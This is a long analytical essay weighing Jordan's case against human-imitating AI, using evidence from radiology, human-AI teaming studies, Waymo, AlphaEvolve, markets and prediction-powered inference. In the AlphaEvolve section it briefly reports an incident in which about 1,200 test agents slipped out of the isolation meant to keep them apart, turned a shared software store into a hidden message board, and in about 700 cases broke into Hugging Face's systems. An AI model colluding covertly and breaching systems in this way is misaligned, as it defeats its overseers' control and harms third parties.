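The forecast went wrong mostly by treating one task as the whole job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went to work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If a program cut the interpretation work by 44%, as in MASAI, it would save such a radiologist about 16% of their time. Hospitals may then order more scans because each is quicker to read.

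So the 2016 advice turned out badly for anyone who followed it, though programs could still take over much more of radiologists' work in the next ten years. Radiologists are protected partly by their skill and partly because hospitals, insurers and courts expect a licensed doctor to sign the report, an expectation that could change.

### When people and AI do worse together

Pairing a person with the machine seems a natural way to deal with the weaknesses of both. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

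People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Combining the two improved performance when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and reduced it when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed one experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, while people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice. The AI also scored 73% at identifying birds in pictures, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the advice. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they studied.

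A doctor who overrules an accurate program can make the results worse overall, even while fixing some of its mistakes. Suppose a program is right about 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor overrules it in 16 cases. The doctor corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes but spoils 12 of its correct answers, so together they get 82 right. When a program is usually right, the doctor has many more chances to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one.

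Most of those experiments used AI from before ChatGPT. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search and read the literature, and found the same pattern across 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included the AI working alone. The researchers also checked only a small sample of the agents' work by hand. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task, which also fits MASAI, where the program sorted the mammograms and the radiologists made the diagnoses.

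AI seems to help doctors less with medical reasoning than with spotting things in images. In a trial reviewed by Sánchez, 50 doctors worked through written descriptions of difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One explanation, which the trial did not test, is that a doctor can check a marked spot on an X-ray by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one.

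Someone had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts, so we can't safely conclude that the doctors should have stayed out of it. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which ordinary people had to supply the facts themselves. Given the full description of a case, the chatbots identified the medical problem about 95% of the time. Volunteers who described the same case to the same chatbots identified it less than 35% of the time, no better than volunteers who used other sources such as a search engine. The chatbots in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for what a patient has left out.

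Relying on AI can also make people worse at their own part of the work. In one experiment, 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 46% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. The experimenters had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would get wrong, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often it happens.

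In a colonoscopy, doctors look for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. In a randomised trial, doctors found such growths in 55% of patients when they used AI and 40% when they did not. But at four Polish centres, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28% to 22% after doctors had begun to use AI routinely. This comparison covered only the three months before and the three months after, and something else may have changed in that time.

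Liability for mistakes is another problem. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

These results support Jordan's view that a skilled machine doesn't automatically make a good service, but they somewhat weaken the case for his preference for tools that extend people's abilities over machines that replace them. The experiments suggest that when the machine is better than the person, a person assisted by the machine often does worse than the machine would alone. Dividing the work sensibly between them may solve this, though the evidence is still mostly a correlation across studies.

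### Cars without air traffic control

Jordan expected self-driving transport to look more like air traffic control than like today's "loosely-coupled, forward-facing, inattentive human drivers". Air traffic controllers track aircraft and tell pilots where to fly, so airliners don't depend on their pilots seeing each other. On a road, cars, traffic lights and some central system would constantly exchange information and adjust to each other. Jordan warned that focusing on imitating human abilities might distract engineers from building such a system.

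Each car run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), and the car's own computers decide when to brake and turn. The cars share the streets with human drivers, obey the same lights and signs, and need no signals from other cars or from the road. Customers summon them with an app, as they would a taxi. In this sense the cars do what a human driver does, with better sensors and constant attention.

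Waymo publishes its crash record, which by the end of June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

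The last row means about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent, and injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent. The smallest improvement was in rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found almost the same reductions for pedestrians and junctions, so those reductions changed little as the distance grew nearly fivefold.

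The company made three main adjustments to make the comparison between its cars and human drivers fairer. It counted only crashes serious enough to appear in both sets of records, because it has to report even minor contacts to the US road safety agency, while people often don't report a crash at all. It assumed that the police never hear of 32% of the human crashes that injure someone, and raised the human rate accordingly. It also gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which matters a lot because the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

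The second adjustment is the easiest to doubt because it applies a national estimate to particular cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries don't use this adjustment. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer-reviewed and included a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

The comparison is limited in two ways. First, it is weak evidence about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes in this distance. Second, Waymo's cars drive only where the company has already made detailed maps of features such as kerbs, lanes and traffic lights, so the car mainly has to detect what has changed. The figures show that the service is much safer than human drivers on the streets Waymo has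 chosen, but not that its cars could drive anywhere a person can.

The cars also use remote human helpers. When a car's software can't reliably interpret a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a question to a helper, who answers or suggests a path but does not steer. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. With more than forty cars per helper, there are far too few helpers to be driving the cars remotely, but the service does depend on them.

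### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there with hazard lights on, blocking traffic. The company suspended its service that evening.

The cars had recognised the dark traffic lights. The company said afterwards that its cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But a car sometimes sent a helper a request to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out at once, requests arrived faster than the helpers could answer them, and the waiting cars made the congestion worse.

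A power cut could quickly overwhelm the remote helpers who assist driverless cars. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every two hours, and a helper can handle 120 requests an hour. That makes 500 requests an hour, or work for about four helpers. During a power cut, each car reaches 20 junctions an hour where the traffic lights are out, and requests help at one in five of them. That makes 4,000 requests an hour, or work for about 33 helpers, even though each car is driving as well as before. Human drivers also make mistakes at these junctions, but they don't have to wait for help from the same small group of people.

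This is the sort of problem Jordan had in mind, because it arises when many users depend on the same thing at the same time, and better vision would not have solved it. The company said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That is a small step toward air traffic control, since the cars would be using information from beyond their own sensors.

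Other incidents had more to do with rules and responsibility. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars in Austin had repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses. In October 2023 another driver's car threw a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because regulators thought the company had withheld information, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis a year later.

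Jordan's forecast was partly wrong and partly right. The large gain in safety came from cars that each do a driver's job, without central traffic control, road pricing or a market for routes, so working on a human skill was evidently not a distraction. He was right that engineers would have to solve problems with little relation to human abilities, such as maps, remote help and a whole fleet stopping at once. He could also reply that a few thousand robotaxis are not yet a transport system. If most cars in a city drove themselves, coordinating them might save a great deal of time and fuel. That is a reason to build such a system later, but Waymo didn't have to wait for it.

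### Is the argument trivial?

If Jordan means only that a part is not a whole, he is right, but one could object that this is too obvious to need an essay. An airline needs more than engines, and nobody considers that a fault in the engines.

Influential people and institutions have acted as if a system's skill were almost enough for it to work in practice. Hinton based advice about an entire profession on a program's skill at reading images. In 2020, the American and European rules for approving medical AI focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require that the systems leave patients better off.

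The claim also becomes more informative if one asks what exactly is missing. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer an economic model that distinguishes competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which determines how well a group still works as it grows. In their example, a coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so the model takes their harmonic mean, which stays low if either skill is low:

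Competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of both has an average skill of 5 at each task and a competence of 5. An AI with a skill of 3 at both tasks has a competence of 3, so it beats each person individually but loses to the team if it coordinates no better than they do. A benchmark that compares the AI with one person would give the wrong impression of whether the AI or the team is more useful to a customer.

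Imas and colleagues think this helps explain why AI has improved so much but has so far had relatively little effect on the economy. Their model doesn't prove this interpretation, and slow adoption or regulation could have the same effect. The model also implies that skilled machines may not always fall short. Copies of an AI can share everything they know, and if they learned to coordinate better than people, they could supply much of what a skilled machine now lacks.

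Perception was sometimes the main obstacle to a useful system, so a bolder version of Jordan's argument, that it never was, would be false. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun credits convolutional networks with making automatic emergency braking possible, and says that such systems have led to 40% fewer frontal collisions. His evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the study he cites looked at low-speed braking in rear-end crashes and appeared in 2015, when carmakers had hardly begun to use such networks. But carmakers working with the US road safety agency later found that automatic braking reduced the rate at which cars hit the one ahead by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017, and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023.

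Automatic braking, like the Swedish mammogram program, works so well because it adds the missing part, perception, to a system that already exists. The driver handles everything else, and the machine only has to detect one kind of danger in time. Adding perception saved lives without any new infrastructure.

Perception was a major obstacle for driverless cars for a long time, though rarely the only one. In the first US military contest for self-driving vehicles, in 2004, the best vehicle completed about 7 of the 142 miles. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, and the safety driver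 was looking at a phone. Better perception or almost any of the other safeguards could have saved her.

The bolder version is more convincing for places where machines already see well. Once the program arrived in the Thai clinics, reading the pictures was no longer the main problem, and in San Francisco the cars were waiting for people to respond. Neither service could have existed without machine vision, but further progress in vision would have helped them little.

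## Whether assistance and infrastructure need human-like AI at all

Some of the world's largest services never depended on machine vision or any other imitation of a human skill. Jordan's best-known example is the search engine. In *AI at Planetary Scale*, an interview on the High Signal podcast, he also describes the systems companies built around 2000 to run their supply chains. These systems learned from data on tens of thousands of linked computers, and Jordan points out that no person could have managed supply chains of that size. Banks used similar methods to detect fraud.

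Recommendation programs need little knowledge to be useful. Suppose 300 of a shop's 10,000 customers have bought a camping stove, including 60 of the 200 who bought a tent. Stove buyers make up 30% of tent buyers but only 3% of all customers, so the program shows stoves to people who buy tents, without any knowledge of what camping is. A shop assistant could have guessed this pair but couldn't check every pair among millions of products.

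These cases show that machines can assist people and run infrastructure without human-like AI, but each shows it only for the problem it solves. A tutor needs considerable skill in language to follow a child's muddled explanation, and a household robot has to see. So Jordan is right about some important problems, and the dispute is about how many of the others are more like tutoring than search.

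### Building the engineer first

People who want to build human-level AI have one answer for both assistance and infrastructure. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis's slogan for it: "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else."

1. Human engineers designed the search engines, supply chains and hospitals that we have.
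2. A human-level AI could do any intellectual work that those engineers did.
3. Companies could run thousands of copies of it, day and night.
4. The copies would therefore solve most problems of assistance and infrastructure, including those that nobody knows how to tackle today.
5. So it is better to invest in human-level AI than to work on these problems one at a time.

In his 2018 essay, Jordan replied that nobody founded the chemical industry by first building an artificial chemist and asking it to design a factory. This is a good reason not to wait for a machine that may be many decades away. But the industry did have human chemists, so the analogy shows only that an artificial one was unnecessary. It could still have been a good investment if someone could have built it in ten years. Jordan's reply therefore depends on human-level AI being far off, and it has weakened as his claim about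 progress has become harder to defend.

Jordan also argued that people are poor at the large-scale decisions infrastructure requires, because evolution never prepared us to make them. A faithful imitation of a person would be very bad at routing a million parcels, but a human-level AI could write a program to route them, as human engineers do. Jordan foresaw this answer too, and wrote that an AI might in principle correct human failings and handle problems of any size, but he considered this science fiction and a poor basis for planning.

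### AlphaEvolve and the artificial chemist

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) presented something close to what Jordan had dismissed. AlphaEvolve uses Google's general-purpose Gemini models to improve other programs, including some that run Google's infrastructure. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator, which is a separate program that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then repeats three steps.

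1. It picks earlier versions from its database and asks a language model to change them.
2. It runs each new version, and the evaluator scores the result.
3. It adds the best correct versions to the database, keeping some variety so that the search does not get stuck.

One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was Borg, which assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, and machine B has 8 processors and 5 gigabytes free. If the job goes to B, 6 processors are left with only 1 gigabyte. Most jobs need more memory than that, so those processors sit idle. If the job goes to A, another job like it still fits. AlphaEvolve found a simple scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, which in a fleet of a million machines would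 be equal to 7,000 machines. Google had already used the rule for more than a year when it announced AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google DeepMind reports that such work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, mentions electricity grids among the applications. According to Digital Today, the delivery company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to cut the distance it travels by more than 15,000 km a year, which is roughly what one family car covers and a small saving for a whole company. Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, writes that the system became generally available to businesses in July 2026.

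This counts against Jordan's view, because a model that learned mainly from human writing improved infrastructure far too large for any person to run by hand. The result doesn't show that such models are necessary, since Borg had worked for many years without one and the gain was under one percent. But it makes investing in general-purpose models look much more sensible, even for someone who cares only about infrastructure. The linear programming results of November 2026 are further evidence, because planners in transport and industry use that kind of mathematics every day.

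AlphaEvolve still needs someone to write the evaluator. For a data centre this is fairly easy, because a simulator can replay old jobs and count the wasted capacity. An evaluator for a city's traffic would have to predict how drivers respond to each change and weigh a nurse's shorter commute against a quieter street for residents. Better AI could help with the prediction, but how to weigh these benefits is a political choice. AlphaEvolve can therefore improve parts of a system once people have decided what the system is for.

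Designing a whole factory also takes many engineers, and AI agents are still poor at working together. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents worsened performance by 39% to 70% on plans whose steps depend on each other. They also describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents learned to cooperate, but not on anything their testers wanted. About 1,200 agents were taking part in security tests that should have kept them apart, but they found a shared store of software, turned it into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

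Imas and colleagues' economic model gives a sense of how much better coordination could change. In their example, the most productive size for a firm is

Best size = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

where *c* measures how well its members coordinate. At *c* = 0.75, about the level of their human specialists, the best size is 6. At 0.95 it is 34, and as *c* approaches 1 it grows without limit. Copies of an AI that passed this threshold could form one giant firm and do much of what thousands of competing firms do now. The researchers present this as a scenario, not a forecast. Such a firm would need some way to get the information that a market collects from its many buyers and sellers.

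### Markets and the road to the airport

Jordan's third reply is that intelligences other than the human mind are also worth learning from. Brendan McCord, whom Brookings describes as the founder of the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had doubted this in a comment on the essay, arguing that the brain is the only model we have.

Jordan's counterexample was the market that supplies a city with food, which he explains in the High Signal interview. Someone with a load of tomatoes sees that one side of San Francisco has too few and drives them there. Many such decisions together let the supply adapt to changes, and such markets have worked in small towns and large cities for hundreds of years.

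In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested whether a market's intelligence comes only from the people in it. They replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers but never traded at a loss. The programs achieved close to 99% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. The market was very simple, and harder ones need cleverer traders. But much of the intelligence was evidently in the trading rules, so McCord was wrong to think that there is no other model. Markets are a limited model, though, because they are good at deciding who gets what but unsuited to tasks like following a child's explanation.

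Jordan uses the route to the airport to explain what a market adds to a recommendation. An app can recommend the same film to a million people because they can all watch it, but recommending the same road to all of them would congest it.

Suppose 4,000 drivers are going to the airport. The expressway takes 20 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. The back road always takes 40 minutes.

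| How drivers choose | Cars on the expressway | Time on the expressway | Average time for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app sends everyone to the road that is faster when empty | 4,000 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Each driver takes whichever road is faster at the moment | 2,000 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| The expressway charges a $5 toll | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 37.5 minutes |

Live traffic information fixes the worst of the problem. But in the second row both roads take 40 minutes, so drivers gain nothing from the expressway. They keep joining it until it is as slow as the back road, because none of them bears the delay they cause others.

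The third row assumes that 1,000 of the drivers are late for a flight and would pay $1 to save a minute, while the other 3,000 would pay 20 cents. Saving 10 minutes is worth $10 to a late driver and $2 to anyone else, so only the late drivers pay the toll. The app could get the same traffic by sending 1,000 random drivers to the expressway, but only about 250 of them would be late. The time saved would be worth 250 × $10 + 750 × $2 = $4,000, compared with $10,000 under the toll.

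A far more intelligent app would have the same difficulty, because it can't see who is late, and if it asks, everyone has a reason to say yes. A toll makes people reveal how urgently they need to travel, which no amount of computing can work out from a map. It does so imperfectly, since a cleaner who is late for work may be unable to pay what a tourist can pay easily, though a city could return the money to residents. The example shows that even a brilliant planner would need something like a market, but the planner could still be useful, and a human-level AI could set the toll.

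Stockholm has used congestion charges since a trial in 2006, which cut traffic into and out of the centre by about a fifth. The scheme uses cameras to read number plates, which requires a narrow form of machine vision but not human-like AI.

### Paying people to reveal what they know

In his 2025 paper on a collectivist, economic view of AI, Jordan develops this idea into a general programme. He thinks designers need three styles of thinking. Computational thinking deals with processing information at scale, inferential thinking with what data imply for people not in the data, and economic thinking with participants who have their own goals and know things the designer does not. He complains that existing fields combine these styles two at a time. Machine learning, for example, joins computing and statistics but contains hardly any economics.

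Jordan's example of combining statistics and economics is a buyer who tests products before allowing them on the market. Suppose a worthless product passes the test 5% of the time by luck, each test costs the supplier $10,000, and a product that passes earns $1 million. The expected profit on each worthless product is 0.05 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $40,000, so a supplier profits by submitting as many as possible. If 900 of 1,000 submissions are worthless, about 45 of them will reach the market even though the test works as designed. If each test costs the supplier $50,000, the expected profit on a worthless product drops to zero, while a product with an 80% chance of passing is still very profitable. Jordan and his colleagues study menus of such contracts, from which suppliers choose based on what they privately know.

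Jordan also applies economic thinking to language models. A search engine sends readers to the websites whose writing it uses, but a chatbot that answers the question itself keeps the reader, so the writers lose the traffic that used to reward them. He proposes a market that pays creators directly. At the music company United Masters, one learned recommendation system connects musicians with listeners and another connects them with brands that need songs. Musicians get paid when a brand uses their song. More than 1.5 million musicians have signed up. However, Jordan sits on the company's board, and the number of sign-ups doesn't show how many musicians earn a living from it.

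### Correcting many predictions with a few measurements

The other alternative is a statistical method for using predictions that may be wrong. Researchers often have a model that makes predictions cheaply and a true measurement that costs a lot. They can trust the predictions and risk a biased answer, or use only the few measurements and get a vague one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, a paper that Jordan co-wrote, combine the two. For an average, the estimate is

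Estimate = (average prediction for the *N* unmeasured cases) − (average of prediction minus truth for the *n* measured cases)

The second part measures the model's bias, and the formula subtracts it. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*V*₁/*n* + *V*₂/*N*)

where *V*₁ is the variance of the model's errors and *V*₂ the variance of its predictions. Because *N* is usually huge, the margin depends mostly on *V*₁, so it shrinks as the model's errors become more consistent.

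Suppose a model uses satellite pictures to classify 10,000 plots of rainforest, and labels 30% of them as cleared by people. Rangers then visit another 100 plots, chosen at random. The model labeled 32 of these as cleared, but the rangers find that only 24 are. It had misclassified 10 intact plots as cleared and 2 cleared plots as intact. The model overestimates by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 8% = 22%, with a margin of 6.7 points. The visits alone would give 24% with a margin of 8.4 points, and the rangers would need about 158 visits to match the smaller margin. The predictions alone would give a margin of only 0.9 points, but their estimate of 30% is almost certainly wrong.

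Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Cells often attach small chemical groups to a protein after making it, and biologists wanted to know whether this happens more often in the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Another team had used AlphaFold's predictions to identify those parts and treated the predictions as facts. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared this approach with measurements for 10,803 positions in proteins and found that it considerably overestimated the association and gave a margin of error that was far too small. With the correction, 316 measurements were enough to show that the association exists, whereas researchers would have needed 799 without any predictions.

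| Measurements needed to establish a finding | With corrected predictions | Measurements alone |
|---|---|---|
| Protein changes, using AlphaFold | 316 | 799 |
| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| Forest loss in the Amazon | 21 | 35 |
| Gene activity in yeast | 764 | 900 |

The saving ranges from 60% for the proteins to 15% for the yeast genes. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with a bad enough model, the original method can do worse than the measurements alone, and adds a weight that reduces the influence of poor predictions. But *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that choosing the weight with the same few measurements that go into the estimate can make the margin too small again. Researchers can also choose which cases to measure. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) tested several methods on the AlphaFold data, and all those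 that used predictions made each measurement worth at least two.

The method supports Jordan's view because AlphaFold predicts protein shapes far better than any person could, yet scientists who trusted it completely still got a wrong answer. A human-level AI scientist would also need some true measurements to find out how biased its predictions were. Those measurements would have to come from the right population, since measurements from an old ultrasound machine can't correct predictions about a new one. But the method also gives progress in AI a practical value, because a more accurate model reduces the number of measurements that people have to pay for. The two kinds of work help each other, so it is odd to treat them as rivals.

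### Whether imitation is the wrong investment

Assistance and infrastructure compete with human-like AI for money, and some economists think too much of it goes to imitating people. Siddarth and colleagues, including Jordan and the economist Daron Acemoglu, made this case in 2021. They criticised the leading laboratories for judging machines against people, valuing machines that work without human involvement, and concentrating decisions in a few hands. Microsoft had just put $1 billion into OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. Siddarth and colleagues praised AlphaFold as a better kind of project because it worked on something that computers already did better than people and that medical researchers needed.

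They also argued that human level is the least useful level for researchers to aim at. In their view, a machine far below or far above that level is a poor substitute for workers, so improving it is beneficial. A machine close to human level does replace workers, and the harm to them undermines the gain in productivity. The size of that gain also matters. If a company pays a telephone agent $20 an hour and the agent's next best job would pay $15, a machine that does the same work for $19 saves the company $1 but costs the agent $5, leaving the two $4 worse off overall. If the machine costs $10, the company saves $10 and the two are $5 better off overall. Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) reports that Acemoglu calls the first case "so-so automation" and fears it more than very powerful AI. Self-checkout tills are a typical example.

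In a 2022 essay, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson called a related danger the "Turing Trap". When machines can replace workers, workers lose bargaining power, and wealth and political influence pass to the people who control the machines. It is a trap because those who lose out then have little power to change anything. Brynjolfsson also thinks imitating humans is too modest a goal, because most of the rise in living standards came from doing things nobody could do before. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated all the work of the time, people would have had plenty of pottery and tunics without any labour, but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

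This is a good argument against machines that only imitate. It applies less well to the general-purpose models of 2026, which companies use both to imitate workers and to do things no worker could. AlphaEvolve came from the kind of laboratory that Siddarth and colleagues criticised, and it did what they admired in AlphaFold. They predicted that aiming to match people would most likely produce brittle technology, which now looks too pessimistic. Their worry about who benefits is harder to dismiss. In a World Bank presentation, *Not All Is Well with AI*, Acemoglu (2026) lists experiments in which AI made programmers, writers and customer service staff more productive, but describes the overall results as mixed.

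The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied to Brynjolfsson that automating one person's task can augment someone else. London's taxi drivers spent years memorising the city's streets. Navigation apps automated that skill, which hurt the drivers who had it but let many others earn money by driving. An engineer trying to imitate an expert taxi driver's memory would therefore have augmented other drivers.

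Imas and colleagues' model adds a case that fits neither description. In their example, all fourteen workers keep their jobs after the introduction of an AI that only matches the average person, but the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 because the AI makes their product cheaper.

A government would therefore find it hard to fund augmentation and discourage automation, since the same program can do both and its designers may not know in advance who will use it. Brynjolfsson suggests that the United States stop taxing work more heavily than capital. This would remove an artificial reason to replace people without requiring anyone to decide which machines imitate them.
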